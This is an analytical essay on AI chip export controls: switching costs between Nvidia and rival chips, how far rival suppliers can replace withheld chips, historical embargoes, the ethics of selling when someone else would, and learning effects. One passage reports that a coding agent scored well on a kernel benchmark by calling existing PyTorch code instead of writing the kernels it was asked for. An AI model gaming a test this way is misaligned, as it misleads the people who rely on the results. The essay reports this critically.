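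The few companies that have published details of their training runs report similar efficiency on rival chips and on Nvidia's. In 2022 Google reported training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, on 6,144 TPUs at about 46% of their peak speed. Training became unstable about 20 times, and each time the engineers restarted from a saved copy and skipped some of the data. In 2025 Huawei reported about 50% for Pangu Ultra on 8,192 Ascend chips, but only 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on about 6,000. Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

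Google and Huawei have each trained large models on chips they designed themselves, but this doesn't show that a customer could do it as easily. DeepSeek's experience suggests that it is much harder. Anthropic's use of Google's TPUs is better evidence that switching is possible, though several of its engineers came from Google.

Nvidia still dominates outside the largest laboratories. Ríos and colleagues searched the documentation of 3,876 popular models on the Hugging Face platform and found signs of Nvidia chips in 1,581. Over 40% of the models showed no sign of any chip, so Nvidia appears in at least two-thirds of the rest. The method may count some AMD users as Nvidia users, because PyTorch code for AMD's chips also uses the word "cuda".

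The lead is even larger in research papers. Air Street Press counts how often papers name each kind of chip, and projects the totals for 2026 from papers published before June.

| Chip | Mentions in 2025 | Mentions in 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, all chips | about 40,300 | 44,715 |
| Apple | 741 | 998 |
| AMD | 251 | 472 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 137 | 213 |

Nvidia accounts for about 91% of the 2026 mentions, and AMD for 1%. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7% while Google's TPU shipments grew rapidly, so the count poorly reflects what large companies do. OpenAI has contracted for more capacity on other suppliers' chips than on Nvidia's. This difference between researchers and laboratories fits the switching condition, since a university group has little to gain from a cheaper chip and depends heavily on other people's code.

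### Whether coding agents have cut the cost

Anthropic told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get one model's prompt processing running on AMD's MI355X, instead of up to 12 months. The model wrote almost all of the kernels, according to *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026). Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, had described similar work, possibly the same project, at an AMD event in July. He said one engineer gave Claude access to a rack of MI355Xs and left it to run over a weekend, and by Monday it had produced a chart of steadily rising performance (李, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*).

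This result is impressive, but it covers only part of switching chips. Prompt processing is one stage of inference, and training is harder. The software reached "usable" performance, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), but that description doesn't establish how it compares with good hand-written code. Anthropic is also buying a newer AMD chip with different instructions, so it will have to repeat some of the work. The company had reason to impress investors before its stock market listing.

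Several studies from 2026 tested machine-written kernels more systematically. For Ascend chips, *AscendCraft* (2026) and work by Pan and colleagues presented systems that write new kernels, while *AscendOptimizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to speed up kernels that already worked. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) tested models on AMD's chips. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents 30 operations from Alibaba's data centres. They asked for code in an AMD language but do not name the non-Nvidia chip they used.

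| Study | Chip | Correct results | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AscendCraft* | Ascend | 90.4% of 52 kernels | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Ascend | started from correct code | 1.21 times the existing code |
| Yang and colleagues | unnamed | up to 84.8% or more | at best 10.7% of the hardware limit |
| *AMDKernelVault* | AMD | 24% for GPT-5, 34% for a small specialised model | – |
| Pan and colleagues | Ascend 950PR | 98.3% of hidden test cases | 1.33 times the existing code |

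The 84.8% score comes from a single agent, Qwen3.7-Max, and overstates what it could do. Only 43.8% of its code was in the language Yang and colleagues asked for, and the agent often passed by calling PyTorch's existing code instead of writing a kernel.

Agents did much better on Ascend chips once they had the right information and could test their code. Claude Sonnet 4 working alone got 13% of kernels right on the benchmark where *AscendCraft* got 90.4%. *AgenticCANN* (2026) gave its agents expert notes on Ascend's hardware and programming, which raised their success rate on simple kernels from 57% to 86%, according to Pan and colleagues. A chipmaker can therefore make up for a lack of public code by writing good documentation for agents. The 98.3% figure is somewhat inflated, however, because it combines the best result for each operation rather than coming from a single run.

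Speed is a harder problem. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Ascend studies compare new kernels with existing ones, such as the versions that come with CANN. A kernel that beats those by a third may still be much slower than the chip allows. In one case, Pan and colleagues' system nearly halved a kernel's running time over 20 rounds and 1,037 calls to a language model, but the kernel still took 12.6 times as long as the theoretical minimum. Its first official submission failed 12 of 20 tests because the agents had developed it on a slightly different Ascend chip.

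Yang and colleagues found that none of the six general-purpose agents they tested matched Alibaba's own kernels. But when they gave an agent measurements of its code and a library of optimisation advice, it wrote two attention kernels that beat the hand-tuned versions. Faster attention matters a lot because one attention operation takes up 36% of the GPU time in their benchmark.

Agents also write slow kernels for Nvidia's chips. *KernelBenchX* (2026) found that 46.6% of correct machine-written kernels were slower than ordinary PyTorch, ranging from 18% on the A100 to 76% on the L20. So the switching cost K has probably fallen a lot, while the lost performance L has fallen less. Most of these studies used models well behind the best of late 2026, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

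Nvidia also uses agents to develop and test CUDA faster, 凤凰网科技 reports, and it has far more chips to test on. AMD's engineers were short of GPUs in July 2026, and even after adding a planned 8,000 GPUs, AMD would have less than a tenth of Nvidia's capacity for software development, according to Shan and colleagues. Agents make this shortage worse because each one needs GPUs to test its code. The shortage therefore slows development of the software that would make AMD's chips easier to adopt.

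### How much of Nvidia's position rests on software

Software is probably now a minor part of Nvidia's leverage over the largest laboratories. Anthropic buys or rents chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and is adding AMD, so that it can "map the right workloads to the right hardware", as Brown says in The Next Web's *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic*. Better software would not let Nvidia's rivals sell many more chips while memory and packaging are scarce, because they could not make them. Software could matter more once supply catches up with demand and buyers can choose freely.

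A supplier can still lose a large customer because of bad software. Microsoft bought AMD's MI300X in 2023, then skipped the next two generations because of poor software and unreliable memory, but has now ordered the MI455X. Shan and colleagues once thought AMD had no chance of catching up with Nvidia. They now think it has a great chance if it can speed up rack production and give its engineers enough GPUs.

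Smaller companies and university groups remain much more dependent on CUDA than larger companies, especially for training. For inference, they can often use open-source software that supports several kinds of chip. A company that only pays for access to someone else's model has no switching cost, because the model's owner chooses the chips.

After a cut-off, the buyer compares the rival's chips with having none. Suppose a laboratory loses rented chips that earn it $10 billion a year, and can get enough rival chips immediately. If moving its software takes 12 months, it loses $10 billion. If the move takes three days, the laboratory loses about $82 million, so the supplier can demand far less. But if the rival chips take a year to arrive, the laboratory loses the $10 billion however quickly its agents can write kernels.

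## The argument that someone else will sell

A cut-off does little harm to a buyer that can soon get other chips, so opponents of export controls often argue that another company will take the order. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at an event in Los Angeles in May 2025, "If we stop participating in a market, someone else will step in." Peddie reports in *Just say no to Huawei Ascend* that Huang pointed to Huawei, which was expanding in places that American companies had left.

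American officials have made the same argument. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national AI project would run on Huawei's Ascend chips. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the news to justify repealing the Biden administration's three-tier limits on chip exports (Lim, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*, 2025). In July Sacks defended the return of Nvidia's H20 to China by arguing that it would blunt Huawei's efforts to win more of the world market (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* links this reasoning to the older idea of foreign availability and suggests that the administration could move to a sliding scale, letting Nvidia sell China better chips as Huawei's improve.

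In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang gave a much fuller version of the argument. He said China has a huge chip industry and plenty of electricity, so its companies can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Patel objected that Huawei's 910C had only a third to a half of the H200's performance. Huang answered that Chinese companies use twice as many chips.

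### What has to be true

The argument depends on four premises:

- Another seller has a comparable chip.
- That seller is willing to supply the buyer.
- It has spare capacity, or can add some quickly.
- The buyer therefore ends up no worse off than if the original sale had gone ahead.

If all of them hold, withholding achieves nothing and costs the seller revenue.

Huang's own answers make it hard to believe that the buyer ends up no worse off. Patel asked how Nvidia could expect to beat Huawei in China with much better chips if Chinese companies would do equally well without them. Huang replied that a buyer with no better choice takes the only one available. That is consistent, but it means the buyer gets something worse. Huang said that "better" meant easier to program, not more computing power, but a buyer still loses time and performance with a chip that is harder to program.

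Huang also claimed that China already has enough computing power to train a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If that were enough for everything Washington worries about, withholding chips would be pointless even if nobody replaced them. Patel replied that there is no such threshold, because a company with more chips can train a better model and run more copies of it. Chinese companies' behaviour supports Patel, since they were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad and would hardly have paid for those if they had enough at home.

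In December 2025 Sacks said China was "rejecting our chips" in favour of its own, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Beijing had discouraged the purchases regardless of what Chinese companies wanted, so the rejection may not mean that Chinese chips had become good enough. McGuire thinks China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips.

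The loss of revenue is uncertain too. Lim reports that Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion hit after the government restricted the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia had designed that chip for the Chinese market, so it probably had few other customers for it. But during a shortage, Nvidia can sell most of its other chips to another customer.

### The replacement fraction

Other suppliers usually replace some of what a seller withholds, but not all of it. The replacement fraction, R, is the share they replace, measured in computing power rather than number of chips because chips differ in speed. A buyer that gets one Ascend 950 for every H200 it loses has replaced all the lost chips but only about half of the lost arithmetic speed.

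Suppose a seller withdraws a small quantity of chips, and the price rises by p percent as a result. The other suppliers, whose share of the market is sf, increase their output by ef × p percent. This adds sf × ef × p percent to the market's total supply. Buyers respond to the higher price by buying |eD| × p percent less. Together the two responses have to equal the quantity withheld:

withheld quantity = (sf × ef × p) + (|eD| × p)

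R is the first term divided by the sum of both, and p cancels out:

R = sf × ef / (sf × ef + |eD|)

Hutong Research estimates that Nvidia had about 55% of the Chinese market in 2025, which leaves 45% for everyone else. The table therefore uses sf = 0.45, along with |eD| = 1. The elasticities are illustrative, since nobody has good estimates of them for AI chips. The last two columns show what happens if the seller withdraws completely, assuming the elasticities stay constant as the price changes.

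| Other suppliers' elasticity (ef) | R, small withdrawal | R, complete withdrawal | Price rise, complete withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 12% | 95% |
| 1 | 31% | 40% | 49% |
| 4 | 64% | 73% | 17% |

Even in the bottom row, buyers have 15% less computing power than before and pay 17% more for it. Other suppliers fully replace the lost supply only if they can expand without limit at the current price, or if buyers will pay whatever it takes to get the same quantity. In the second case, buyers have as much computing power as before but pay much more for it.

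R rises with time, mainly because ef does. In the first weeks, the other suppliers can sell only what they have in stock or can take from other customers. Within a year or so they can improve their yields and add machines, and after several years they can open new factories. Buyers can also adapt their software over time, which makes more of the rival chips usable.

The buyer's shortfall can grow even as R rises, because the original seller's output grows too. Suppose Nvidia would have sold China a million H100-equivalents this year and three million in two years. If R rises from 8% to 31% over that time, the shortfall still grows from 920,000 to about 2.1 million. McGuire forecasts that Huawei's output will fall as a share of Nvidia's total computing power, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on assumptions that McGuire calls very aggressive, with Huawei making four million chips in 2027.

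Huawei's sales alone don't show that it has replaced Nvidia, since R includes only the output that a rival adds because of the withdrawal. Defenders of the argument sometimes cite those sales as proof, as Huang did in the interview when he pointed to Huawei's record year. Eric Xu of Huawei has since said that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But if Huawei would have sold every chip it could make anyway, it has replaced nothing and leads the market only because Nvidia left. This is probably close to the truth in the short run, because Huawei has enough orders but too little memory to fill them.

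### The grain embargo of 1980

The argument works much better for grain. On 4 January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tonnes of American grain to the Soviets. He let another 8 million tonnes go ahead because a 1975 agreement guaranteed them. Much of the cancelled grain was animal feed, and the administration hoped the embargo would reduce Soviet meat production.

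Argentina refused to join the embargo and sold the Soviet Union as much grain as it could, at prices well above the American one. Canada, Australia and the European Community promised not to replace the lost sales, but only partly kept the promise. American officials had expected the Soviet Union to import about 37 million tonnes of grain in the year to June 1980, and it imported about 31 million. On those figures, other sellers replaced roughly 11 of the 17 million tonnes cancelled, for an R of about 65%. The estimate is rough because the cancelled sales covered a slightly different period from the import figures. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg, in *Lessons of the Grain Embargo* (1980), was sceptical that the United States could use food as a weapon at all. President Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981.

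Argentina did this by diverting grain from its usual customers, who bought American grain instead, so it did not need to grow more. The world's grain supply hardly changed. When a seller boycotts one buyer and keeps selling to everyone else, the relevant ef measures how much the other sellers can redirect to that buyer. They can redirect a great deal of a standard product that has many sellers and many buyers.

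AI chips are harder to reshuffle in this way. If Nvidia sells to American companies the chips it would have sold to China, those companies may buy fewer TPUs or AMD chips. But US rules also cover TPUs and AMD's best chips, so China cannot legally buy the ones that become available. Huawei is outside Washington's control, but it already sells almost all its chips in China, so it has few foreign sales to redirect.

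Chinese companies found another way to use Nvidia's chips, by renting ones located in countries such as Malaysia. The US rule of November 2026 aims to stop these "remote computing arrangements", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

### Cold War controls on computers

Controls on computer exports to the Soviet bloc had very different results for different machines.

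In 1978 the Carter administration refused to let the American company Sperry Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency, to protest the trials of dissidents. TASS turned to a French supplier. The computer was an ordinary commercial system, and several Western companies could have provided something similar. Personal computers were even easier to replace. By the late 1980s, companies in many countries were copying IBM's PC AT, some of them in places outside CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls. In 1989 the US Commerce Department concluded that the Soviet bloc could get such machines elsewhere and lifted its controls on them.

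The most powerful computers were harder to get elsewhere. In 1977 the US government stopped Control Data, an American company, from selling its Cyber 76 to the Soviet Union for weather forecasting, and no other country supplied an equivalent. When Japan later began to make supercomputers, it controlled their export too, as a member of CoCom. The Soviet Union had to rely on its own machines, which were years behind. Even its copies of IBM's System/360, a family of general-purpose computers, reached users about seven years after the originals. Because it lacked good substitutes, the Soviet Union also turned to smuggling. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of an American VAX computer on their way there.

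The controls were only one cause of the Soviet lag. Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable components in large numbers, and central planners gave them little reason to improve. China's chip industry is far stronger than the Soviet one was, so China can probably replace more of what it loses to controls. But only a handful of companies make top-end accelerators, and most of them are under the authority of one government or its allies, so the market looks much more like the one for supercomputers in 1980 than the one for personal computers in 1989.

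### China after the November 2026 restrictions

The Commerce Department announced restrictions on remote access on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese customers with large amounts of computing power. Nvidia had already told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

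Kok and colleagues found disruption in the following weeks, when another supplier, had one been ready, would have had a good opportunity to sell. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-East Asia. Chinese factories could do little to make up the difference, and a Maybank analyst expected Chinese companies to compete fiercely for the computing power available in China and to release new models much more slowly.

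By early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is slightly more than Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in all of 2026. The two amounts are not strictly comparable, since cloud customers also pay for buildings and electricity, but Huawei could not take on that much extra business in a few weeks.

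So R was probably close to zero in the first weeks, as one would expect when every other supplier has sold out. Those weeks are a poor guide to R in 2028. They are also a limited guide to the harm, because Chinese companies had not yet lost most of the chips they were already renting. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, and shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can arrive until 21 December. Some of the delayed business may also go ahead under licence. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by moving training to China and running more of their finished models abroad, which would make better use of the chips they have without adding any.

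McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. This gives a rough idea of how long full replacement could take.

### Whether Huawei has chips to export

Most countries want far fewer chips than China does, so Huawei could replace American suppliers in some of them with far less output than Nvidia's. It has been trying to sell abroad. In June 2026 its cloud chief for Latin America said it was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). A month later, Chen (2026) reported plans for a South Korean launch by the end of the year in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*. Huawei has also tried to sell in Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil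 China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*).

Actual sales have been much harder to find. Within days of the Malaysian announcement that Sacks cited in May 2025, the deputy minister's office retracted the remarks about Huawei, and Huawei told Lim that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. In December 2025 McGuire could find no large cluster of AI chips outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated.

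Huawei's bid in Egypt is the best-documented attempt. According to Stan's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026), Huawei offered in August 2026 to build data centres there with 2,008 Ascend chips, and the US State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) reports that the chips would match only a few hundred of Nvidia's best GPUs, and that the sale would have been the first confirmed export of Ascends for an AI data centre, after more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and South-East Asia. The Americans came out ahead in September, as the title of Lee's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026) indicates.

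The Egyptian order would have taken less than 0.2% of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could fill dozens of orders like that by making Chinese customers wait a little longer, and it may think a first foreign contract is worth the delay. So R could be close to 100% for a buyer as small as Egypt, whatever it is for China.

A large order would be harder for Huawei to fill. McGuire points out that the United States planned to sell 35,000 GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates in 2025, with half the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei was making in China that year. Huawei would need about 175,000 Ascend 950DTs to match their 8-bit speed. That is more than half of the 950DTs it is estimated to make in 2026, and Chinese companies want them too.

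Malaysia's project is between these extremes. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI system costing about $490 million, though it had signed nothing. Choosing the 910C would have made Malaysia the first foreign government to openly pick Chinese accelerators over American ones. But the chip had already sold out in China by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*), and Huawei makes it with a dwindling stockpile of foreign memory. In December, after pressure from Washington, Malaysia was preparing to build two systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese (Free Malaysia Today, 2026, *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China*). If the Chinese system goes ahead, it will show that Huawei can supply one foreign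 government, but not that it can supply many at once.

### If the outcome is the same, may one sell?

Suppose the argument is right in a particular case, and the buyer will get the same computing power at the same time whoever sells it. Philosophers have debated whether this makes selling acceptable, usually with weapons as the example.

Whether a sale is excused because someone else would sell is a question only for people who think the sale would be wrong if nobody else were selling. Huang does not seem to think it would be. When Patel compared AI chips to enriched uranium, Huang called the analogy "lousy" and added that China could make the chips itself. Whether China's ability to make chips excuses selling them matters a lot if the chips are dangerous, but not if they are harmless.

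Jonathan Glover's paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) deals with two excuses that are easy to confuse. One is that someone else will do it anyway, and the other is that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

Glover uses a story to answer the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits arrive as a hundred villagers are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when a hundred acts together cause a harm, each is responsible for a hundredth of it, so each bandit has still stolen the equivalent of a whole lunch. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies 1% of the chips for a harmful project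 cannot excuse itself by saying that 1% is too little to notice.

This answer doesn't defeat the excuse that someone else will do it, because another company's chip may replace one that a company refuses to sell, while a bean that a bandit leaves in the bowl stays there. Glover judged acts largely by their consequences and thought the excuse could sometimes be good, but the person using it has to count all the consequences. Refusing might encourage others to refuse, for example, and people who want to make a sale are likely to overestimate how easily someone else would replace them. Glover was also wary of people who refuse only to keep their hands clean, because they may be putting their own virtue ahead of the people who will suffer.

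Bernard Williams had more sympathy for people who refuse to do something they think is wrong, even if someone else will do it. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he imagines George, a chemist with small children who needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably do the research with more enthusiasm.

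By taking the job, George would support the family and slightly slow the research. Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one with the best consequences, should therefore tell George to take it. Williams thought they would be wrong. Their theory makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for George's own work. It also requires George to set aside the convictions central to George's life whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have the best consequences.

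One reply is that George's integrity harms other people, namely his family and anyone the weapons later kill. Williams did not think that integrity always comes first. In a companion case, soldiers are about to kill twenty captives, but a traveller named Jim can save nineteen of them by shooting one himself. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot.

The case is also hard to apply to a company. An engineer at Nvidia might have convictions like George's, and integrity would then give that engineer a reason to resign over a sale. But Nvidia as a whole has wanted to sell to China for years, so selling would not betray any commitment of its own, and integrity gives it no reason to refuse.

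Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers an objection that also applies to willing sellers. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can say that the victim would have died anyway, so if only the difference each person makes counts, neither has harmed him. Parfit thought this conclusion absurd and argued that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

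The same thing can happen in a market. Suppose a buyer wants 100 chips for a harmful purpose. Companies A and B could each supply all 100, and company C could supply 20.

| Who refuses | Chips the buyer gets | Replacement fraction |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 100 | 100% |
| B only | 100 | 100% |
| A and B | 20 | 20% |

A and B can each truthfully say that refusing alone would change nothing, but together they decide whether the buyer gets 80 of the chips.

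"Group Morality" (1987), by the philosopher Frank Jackson, replied that in cases like this the group acts wrongly, but its members may not. If B is certain to sell, A cannot protect anyone by refusing, and A has to take B's decision as given. Parfit's example also differs from most sales because both of his killers shoot, whereas B may only be waiting in case A refuses. It is not obvious that A belongs to a group with someone who has done nothing yet.

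A government with authority over both A and B can stop them together, so it cannot use each company's excuse that the other will sell anyway. When Washington asks whether someone else will sell, it should count only sellers that it and its allies cannot stop, such as Huawei. It should not count AMD as a replacement for Nvidia.

People often say that refusing to sell would make no difference when they mean it would make little difference. Parfit lists ignoring small effects and small chances among the common mistakes in moral reasoning. Suppose a company could withhold 100,000 chips, with a 90% chance that rivals would replace them all and a 10% chance that they would replace none. Refusing would probably change nothing, but on average it would keep 10,000 chips from the buyer. If rivals would replace 64% of the chips (an R of 64%), refusing would keep 36,000 from the buyer. Delaying the buyer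 also matters if its plans are more dangerous now than they will be in two years.

The seller can still argue that the benefits of the sale outweigh such an effect. But pointing to a competitor is no longer enough to justify the sale, so the seller has to say what the benefits are and how much harm the extra chips would do.

Even if R is 100%, many people would say that sellers are responsible for what they do. The law takes this view of serious crimes. A hired killer cannot escape conviction by proving that another killer was available for the same fee.

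Selling chips is very different from killing someone, because the buyer decides what to do with them, most uses are harmless, and the seller may not know about the harmful ones. The case for refusing is therefore much stronger when a seller knows that a particular buyer will use the chips to hurt people than when it only knows that some Chinese company wants them. People who judge acts purely by their consequences would reject this case entirely, since by assumption the outcome is the same either way.

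A company can refuse to sell for this reason without believing that its refusal protects anyone. A government usually needs to believe that a ban on sales will protect someone, because the ban also hurts companies and workers who do not share its objection.

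## Whether withholding chips speeds up rival suppliers

Over time, rival sellers replace more of a withheld supply by building factories and improving their chips. Opponents of export controls argue that a cut-off speeds this up. If they are right, a supplier that withholds chips because the buyer has no close substitute helps rivals develop one sooner.

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, was the best-known advocate of this view. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 he complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and called it a mistake to keep Chinese researchers from building AI on American technology. He went further in the April 2026 interview with Patel, saying that American policy had "accelerated their chip industry" and forced Chinese developers to concentrate on Chinese chips.

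Geopolitical Monitor argues that export controls delay a Chinese alternative but make it inevitable, because companies that cannot count on American chips have to prepare to do without them. Some Chinese analysts agree. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute expects developers to adapt their software to domestic chips, which would weaken the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA.

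### How a cut-off could strengthen a rival

The argument has four steps:

- Domestic chipmakers get customers that they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia.
- The extra revenue pays for research.
- The chipmakers learn from making more chips.
- Developers write software for domestic chips, which makes those chips more useful to the next buyer.

The first two steps are an example of induced innovation. John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes more expensive, companies look for inventions that let them use less of it. A ban is like an enormous price rise, so it makes a replacement much more valuable.

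The third step is learning by doing. In many industries, the cost of making one more unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total past output doubles:

cost of the next unit = cost of the first unit × Q^(−b)

A chip maker's unit cost is proportional to Q^(−b), where Q is the number of units it has made so far and b measures how fast it learns. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, found that memory-chip makers cut their costs by an average of 20% each time their cumulative output doubled, which makes b about 0.32. At that rate, a company that has made a million chips and makes another million this year would lower its unit cost by 20%. If imports took half of this year's sales, the company would make only 500,000 more chips and lower its unit cost by 12%.

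Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped little with the next. If the same is true of accelerators, the extra sales Huawei makes today will not give it a lasting advantage.

Dependence on Nvidia's software could last longer. Huang worries that Chinese developers will design their open models to run best on Chinese chips, and that other countries will then buy those chips to run the models. Patel objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and Chinese companies still became strong competitors. Huang answered that drivers can easily change car brands, but that computing platforms are very hard to replace. Replacing them is harder for small developers than for large ones. Alibaba and ByteDance buy enough chips to justify rewriting their software, so selling them Nvidia chips would not necessarily keep them dependent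 on CUDA.

There is little evidence yet that developers have moved to rival chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) found that after the policy changes it studied, Chinese developers increased their activity in open-source language-model projects much more than American developers did. But an open-source project can still depend on Nvidia's CUDA software. In Air Street Press's count of research papers, Nvidia's chips get about 200 times as many mentions as Huawei's Ascend 910.

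### A rival that already sells everything it makes

Even if a chipmaker learns from every sale, imports do not slow its learning unless they take sales away from it. A company with more orders than it can fill loses none:

lost sales = domestic capacity + imports − demand

If the result is negative, the domestic company loses nothing, and its loss cannot exceed its capacity. In this example, quantities are in thousands of chips a year and the price stays the same.

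| Situation | Domestic capacity | Imports | Demand | Domestic sales | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage, no imports | 100 | 0 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Shortage, with imports | 100 | 150 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| After expansion, no imports | 250 | 0 | 300 | 250 | 0 |
| After expansion, with imports | 250 | 150 | 300 | 150 | 100 |

During the shortage, importing 150,000 chips does not reduce the domestic company's sales. Once the company has expanded, the same imports reduce its sales by 40%. If demand had grown to 400,000 chips by then, the imports would again not reduce its sales.

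Imports may also hurt a sold-out company by lowering its prices. If each chip costs $10,000 to make and imports bring the price down from $25,000 to $20,000, the profit on 100,000 chips falls from $1.5 billion to $1 billion, which leaves less for research. Imports may also discourage expansion, because a company deciding whether to build a factory considers how many customers it will have when the factory opens, perhaps three years later.

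Huawei is probably still in the shortage rows of the table, since its customers wait more than a year for its latest chips. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would therefore have taken few sales from it. But the three million H200s in McGuire's scenario would provide more computing power than Chinese companies had in total at the end of 2025, including rented and smuggled chips, so it is much less certain that Huawei would still sell out.

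McGuire's main reply to Huang is that Huawei cannot make many more top-end chips, however strong demand is, without EUV machines and enough high-bandwidth memory. This is convincing for the next year or two, but over a longer period demand can loosen some of the limits on Chinese production. For example, CXMT could convert more of its factories to high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese toolmakers have more reason to improve their machines when SMIC cannot buy foreign ones. Developing EUV would take much longer, since ASML worked on it for about two decades before chipmakers began using it for mass production in 2019.

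### Selling cheaply to discourage a rival

A dominant seller can sometimes keep rivals out by charging less than it could, a strategy called limit pricing. Suppose a rival needs to spend F on developing a chip, expects to sell n of them, and can make each one for c. It breaks even at a price of

limit price = c + F/n

If a rival must spend $2 billion on development and expects to sell 400,000 chips that cost $15,000 each to make, the limit price is $20,000. If the dominant seller charges slightly less than that, and the rival expects the price to last, the rival has no reason to enter the market.

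Whether a seller gains by pricing low enough to keep a rival out depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it makes a million chips a year at a cost of $10,000 each. At a price of $30,000, it earns $20 billion a year until a rival arrives after three years and cuts its profit to $4 billion a year. At just under $20,000, it keeps the rival out and earns about $10 billion every year. Ignoring interest, the high price earns more in total for the first eight years, and the low price earns more after that.

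Limit pricing is hard to use against Huawei because Beijing does not require its chip industry to make a profit. If the government pays the $2 billion development cost, the limit price in the example falls from $20,000 to $15,000, and a subsidy on each chip would lower it further. In a shortage, the dominant seller also cannot make enough chips for every buyer at the low price, so the rival can sell to the rest.

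A government may also want low prices because a buyer that gets a bargain has more to lose from a cut-off. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. A month later the Financial Times reported that the remark had offended Chinese leaders and that officials had then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20. A buyer that knows the supplier wants to make it dependent has a good reason to buy elsewhere, even at a higher price.

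### Keeping leverage by limiting its use

When a supplier threatens buyers, or seems likely to, they look for alternatives. In Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion, countries decide how much to support domestic alternatives to a hegemon's products, knowing that the hegemon will make demands later. In the simplest version, about financial services, each country finds it best to stop using the hegemon's service completely, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had expected coercion.

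A simplified example shows why restraint can help the supplier. Suppose American chips are worth 100 to a country and its domestic chips are worth 40. The country can raise the value of its domestic chips to 70 by spending 15 in advance. The supplier can demand at most the difference in value between the two kinds of chip, which is 60 without that spending and 30 with it.

| What happens | The supplier gets | The country keeps |
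|---|---|---|
| The country does not prepare | 60 | 40 |
| The country prepares | 30 | 55 |
| The supplier promises to demand at most 40, and the country does not prepare | 40 | 60 |

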